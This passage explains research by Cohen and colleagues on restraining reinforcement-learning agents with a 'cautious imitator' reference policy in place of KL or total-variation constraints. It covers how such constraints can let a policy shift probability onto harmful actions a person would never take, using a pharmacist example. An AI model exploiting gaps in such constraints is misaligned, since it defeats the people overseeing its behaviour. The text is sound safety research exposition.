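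Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would make things worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 1% would let a policy move one percentage point of probability onto an action the person would never take, even if the reference policy copied the person perfectly.

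Cohen's team proposes changing the reference policy to the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If one plausible model gives the pharmacist a 1 in 100 chance of handing over the drug and another gives zero, the imitator gives zero, and no finite budget allows that action. As long as the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so keeping a policy close to the imitator restrains it at least as tightly as keeping it close to the person. The paper describes this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

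Like the original imitator, the system must sometimes stop and ask a person for help, although it does so less often over time. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Training several models and taking the lowest of their probabilities might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility. A working version would also limit what the system could achieve, because it would rule out both harmful actions and useful ones that no person would think of.
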